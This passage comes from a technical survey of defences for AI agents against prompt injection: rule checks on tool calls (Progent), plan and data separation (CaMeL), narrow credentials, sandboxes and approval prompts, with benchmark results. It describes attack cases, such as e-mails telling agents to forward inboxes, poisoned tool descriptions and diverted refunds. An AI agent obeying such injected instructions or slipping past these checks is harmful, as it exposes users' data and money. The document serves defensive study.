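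Gating does not check the arguments passed to a tool. In the e-mail example, reading the message establishes `recipient_confirmed`, which makes `send_email` visible, but a misled model could still enter a different address.

### Rules over tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that compares every call, including its arguments, with a list of rules. In simplified notation, the shop's rules for one complaint might be:

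```text
allow  pay_refund  when order_id == "1042" and amount <= 60
forbid pay_refund  when payee != "original card"
```

Progent applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default it returns an error that explains the refusal, so the agent can continue with the user's task.

Developers cannot write rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the rules P allow. When the model proposes new rules P′, an SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold together, checks whether

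A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new rules permit nothing that the old ones didn't, Progent applies them immediately. Otherwise someone has to approve them.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that e-mail. The list calls for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding three tools, an expansion that needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting messages to that name, which takes effect automatically. One of the recent e-mails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If this misleads the rule-writing model into adding `send_email`, the solver detects another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

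The solver can check whether permissions grow, but not whether they should. The to-do list and the attacker's instruction both arrive by e-mail and require new tools, so the approver has to tell them apart.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed about the same on both. In these tests the approver accepted every expansion of permissions, to imitate a careless user. The low rates are therefore due mainly to the sensible rules GPT-4o drafted, and only slightly to the guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval. When the first draft of the rules was kept unchanged throughout each AgentDojo run, the attack success rate was 2.5%.

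Progent did less well in tests on newer models. *PACE* tested it on MCPTox, a set of attacks that use poisoned tool descriptions. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Progent lowered the success rate of the most effective group of attacks from 86.9% to 46.4%, while the agent's refusals rose from 28.0% to 78.4%. One likely reason for the weaker results is that the model that writes Progent's rules reads the tool descriptions, which Shi and colleagues assumed were trustworthy. *PACE* also promotes a competing defence, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

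*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) gives a rough comparison of defences' token use and delay on AgentDojo. Its own defence, Tool-Guard, used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Progent used more tokens than Tool-Guard but added less delay.

#### What accurate rules still let through

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns an organisation's written policies into rules for tool calls. Without the rules, attacks succeeded in 46.5% of AgentDojo's banking cases with a Gemma model and 44.1% with a Llama model. With them, harmful calls counted by the benchmark went through in only one case with Gemma and two with Llama, all in travel booking.

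The benchmark's count left out some of the damage. Attackers diverted payments to payees the rules already recognised, and in nine office cases with Llama, the agent deleted what the attacker told it to. In one travel case, the agent e-mailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned in the request. The written policy did not forbid this, so perfect enforcement would not have prevented it.

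Rules also apply only to calls that pass through the check. Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its MCP servers without changes to the agent's code, but the proxy does not control the agent's built-in tools.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

Progent's rule-writing model reads untrusted text whenever it updates the rules. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps such text away from the model that plans the task. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

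1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, before it has seen any outside text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an e-mail or a web page, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This second model has no tools and can only return a value of a specified type.
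4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each call, a policy written as code examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

For a complaint, the plan might be:

```python
mail = read_email("latest complaint")
order_id = ask_quarantined("Which order is this about?", mail, OrderNumber)
refund_order(order_id)
```

A hostile e-mail can change the value of `order_id` but cannot add a fourth line to the program. If the plan took a payee from the e-mail and passed it to `pay_refund`, the attacker could supply their own account number. But the label would show that the number came from an e-mail, and a suitable policy would block the payment. ToolFence, described earlier, also checks where arguments come from, but it lets the agent plan as it goes.

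According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in AgentDojo at comparable task performance. Later tests found a larger loss of performance. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attack, and it completed 49. In 22 others, the plan did not do what the user wanted, which a stronger planning model might fix. In at least 17, CaMeL blocked a plan for a harmless request.

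*PACE* tested CaMeL on AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. The attack columns give the success rate for the most effective group of attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.3% | 62.6% | 35.1% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 28.1% | 75.7% | 60.0% |
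| AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 36.1% | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen-3.8-27B | 32.5% | 0.0% | 63.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.5% | 5.5% | 65.0% | 3.8% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.5% | 0.0% | 74.8% | 0.0% |

The low attack rates on AgentDyn are weak evidence of security, because an agent that completes almost nothing gives an attacker little to hijack. CaMeL may have failed there because a plan written before the agent has read anything cannot include steps that only the data reveals, such as the items on Alice's to-do list. The rates of 28% and 36% on AgentDojo are harder to reconcile with the earlier result. Part of the gap could come from different policies, which CaMeL relies on to protect against altered arguments, or from a different way of counting successes.

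CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, which makes rules about the order of steps hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before any tool runs. They wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts, including one that disconnected a computer without first asking for approval. The extension caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this because they had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

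Designs that track untrusted data often need extra model calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) attributes the extra turns in two related systems to calls to a quarantined model and, in one of them, also to planning steps. Discounts for repeated input offset part of the cost.

### Applying call checks to clicks

Shi and colleagues designed Progent for agents that handle only text, so its rules do not cover clicks. Gong and colleagues trace each click to the function behind it, so they can check clicks as well. Their rules depend on what the user is trying to do. For example, if the user wants to clear out temporary files, the agent may delete only old files in designated folders, but to remove a particular file, the request must name it.

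A language model drafts these rules before the agent is deployed, and developers can then correct them. When Gong and colleagues had a model draft rules for the same function several times, the drafts had an average similarity of only 0.76, where 1 means identical. This inconsistency is a reason not to draft the rules during each task. Across three benchmarks covering APIs, command lines and Android apps, their system blocked more than 99.36% of attacks. It added 6.83% to the running time and lowered task completion by 9.33%. For graphical apps, however, the method analyses the source code, which a developer seldom has for another company's website.

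Planning a graphical task in advance is also hard. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to desktop control, where the plan must anticipate what might appear on the screen. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

Token use depends on how often the planning model steps in. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) compares two such designs with an ordinary screen-controlling agent, all using GPT-5.6 Luna. The CaMeL version, which plans once, used about a fifth of the ordinary agent's tokens per successful task. The other design, which lets the planning model query and approve values, used 7.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent before any discount for repeated input.

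### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Once the harness allows a call, the credential determines what the service will accept. A fixed API key works for anyone who holds it until someone revokes it. OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, can restrict a token to one kind of action, such as sending e-mail. But Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission such as `email.send` does not specify the recipient or the task, so it covers the attacker's message as well as the user's.

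They favour just-in-time credentials, which a service issues only after examining the proposed call. For the complaint about order 1042, the shop's harness could request a token that works once, within five minutes, for a refund of up to €60 on that order. If an attacker then persuaded the model to refund order 1043, the payment service would reject the call. The agent needs an initial identity to request these tokens, but that identity should give it no right to make payments, because an attacker could use that right to bypass the tokens' limits.

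An expiry time alone is a crude limit, because a token may remain valid after the agent has finished the task or expire halfway through it. Surapani and colleagues therefore suggest also limiting how many times the token can be used and tying it to the task. With some token formats, an agent can add restrictions before passing a token to a helper, so the helper receives less authority than the agent has.

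Many services offer only broad permissions. The cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can restrict which categories of tool an agent can call, but according to the survey they do not check whether a user's task justifies a particular call.

### Sandboxes for code and shells

Since a harness cannot reliably judge a shell command or a program from its text, a sandbox limits the effects instead.

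The shop could run `bash` in a sandbox with three kinds of limit. The first is on files. The operating system lets the process write to one working folder and makes everything else on the disk either invisible or read-only. That folder must not contain files that other programs will later run outside the sandbox, such as a start-up script. Otherwise the agent could add a command to one of those files, and the command would later run outside the sandbox.

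The second limit is on network access. The sandbox blocks all connections except those through a proxy, a program that forwards requests only to permitted addresses. For an agent that installs software, the proxy might permit only one package site.

The third keeps credentials outside, as Cloudflare does for generated code. The proxy adds the access key after a request has left the sandbox.

Within these limits, an attacker can still damage the working folder, misuse a service for which the proxy adds a key, or send data to a permitted address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing mail, where an injected instruction can still make the agent put sensitive data in a plausible message.

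*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar leak that involved no attacker. A user asked an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 to copy a settings file from another project into a new one, and later to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contained a private key, which the agent published with the rest of the project. Cutting off the network would have prevented the leak, but also the publication the user wanted. Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off such blanket restrictions quickly.

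One proposal puts smaller sandboxes inside each tool, around the exact line of code that writes a file or opens a connection. The harness sends a policy with every call, so one call may write only to the project folder while another may also contact GitHub. An automated analysis of the tool's code checks that the developer has wrapped every such operation in a sandbox. It can also reveal effects that the tool's description omits, such as a file-writing tool sending usage data to someone else. Tool developers must add the sandboxes, and the user's software must verify that the server is running the code that was analyzed. The approach has been tried on one real MCP server.

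A sandbox also has to be as closed as its operators believe. In 2026, several test environments that developers thought were isolated were actually connected to the internet, as Anthropic described that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

Shells, code interpreters and third-party tools that run on the user's machine need a sandbox, because nobody can predict their effects from the call. Checking the calls and narrowing the credentials is usually enough for a function that has typed arguments and code the developer trusts. A sandbox would add little protection to `refund_order`, because the refund takes place at the payment service. As Surapani and colleagues note, a sandbox may stop a command that erases the disk but cannot check whether the user wanted an e-mail sent. Programs that call a catalogue of tools need both a sandbox and limits on calls and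 credentials.

### What a person can judge before approving

An approval helps only if the person can tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Suppose the harness asks an employee to approve `pay_refund("1042", 60, "original card")`. The employee can compare the order, the amount and the payee with the complaint in a few seconds. Now suppose it asks about this command:

```bash
find . -name "*.tmp" -exec sh clean.sh {} \;
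```

The command runs a script called `clean.sh` on every temporary file. To judge it, the employee would have to open the script, which a previous command may have changed. Adam and colleagues object that permission prompts assume the user can tell what such a command does by reading it. A long program is even harder to judge because some of its arguments do not exist until it runs.

Surapani and colleagues recommend that an approval prompt show the operation, the service, the arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The user should be able to approve the request once, narrow it, edit the arguments or refuse. The harness should build the prompt from the call itself, because if it relies on the model's explanation, an attacker who has misled the model may also influence what the user reads.

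Gong and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead people to approve without thinking, and Surapani and colleagues add that such prompts encourage broad "remember my approval" settings. Direct measurements of how often people accept requests unread are rare, and it is hard to judge how carefully people review requests from their acceptance rate alone. If two of 1,000 requests are hostile, a reviewer who catches both accepts 99.8%, while one who reads nothing accepts 100%. A better test would plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people refuse.

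Shi and colleagues simulated two kinds of reviewer on AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time when the reviewer accepted every expansion of Progent's rules, and never when a security-conscious reviewer checked the first rules and every expansion. The difference is small because the rules had already blocked most attacks, so a careless reviewer would probably do more harm in a system without them. Only 6% of rule updates needed a decision, which leaves a reviewer more time for each than if the harness asked about every call.

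### The case against tight limits

People use agents partly because they cannot list in advance everything that a task will require, and a strict limit blocks useful unexpected actions along with harmful ones. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway with a strict list of permitted payees on 20 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo's banking set. Task completion without an attack fell from 100% to 80% for both models tested, because the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Both models had already resisted every attack without the gateway, so on this test it reduced usefulness without lowering the attack success rate. CaMeL's collapse on AgentDyn supports the same objection to strict limits, as does the large advantage that Mak and colleagues found for shells over narrow tools in software work.

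The banking test used one familiar style of attack, though, and the models still attempted seven calls the attacker wanted. The gateway blocked all seven. The more persistent attackers in Anthropic's tests still hijacked recent models in some scenarios. A developer who removes the limits because a model resists well-known attacks is relying on it to resist new ones too.

How much a limit restricts useful work also depends on the kind of limit. A fixed plan suits tasks whose steps are already determined by the user's request, but works badly when the agent has to discover them. A sandbox preserves much more of a shell's flexibility than a list of permitted commands would. In *aiAuthZ*, the system could have asked a person to approve the new payee instead of refusing any payee not on the list, which would have added one prompt that is easy to judge.

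The table matches each type of tool to the limits that suit it.

| Tool type | Suitable limits | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose function, such as `refund_order` | A credential for that operation alone; a cap on the number and total of calls | Valid calls for the wrong order |
| Function with an open recipient or amount, such as `pay_refund` | Rules on argument values and their sources; approval for new payees | Payments to the wrong known payee; false entries in trusted records |
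| General API or database query | A narrow role or short-lived token; rules on operations | Everything that the role permits, including bulk reading |
| Program that calls a catalogue of tools | A sandbox without direct network access; a check on every call | Data passed from one permitted tool to another |
| Shell or open code interpreter | A sandbox with file and network limits; keys held outside | The working folder; leaks through permitted addresses |
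| Browser or desktop control | A separate profile or virtual machine with only the accounts needed; approval for payments and deletions | Whatever those accounts can do; buttons with misleading labels |
| Third-party MCP tool | A sandbox if it runs locally; minimal data in each call; approval again when its description changes | False results; anything the agent sends to a remote operator |
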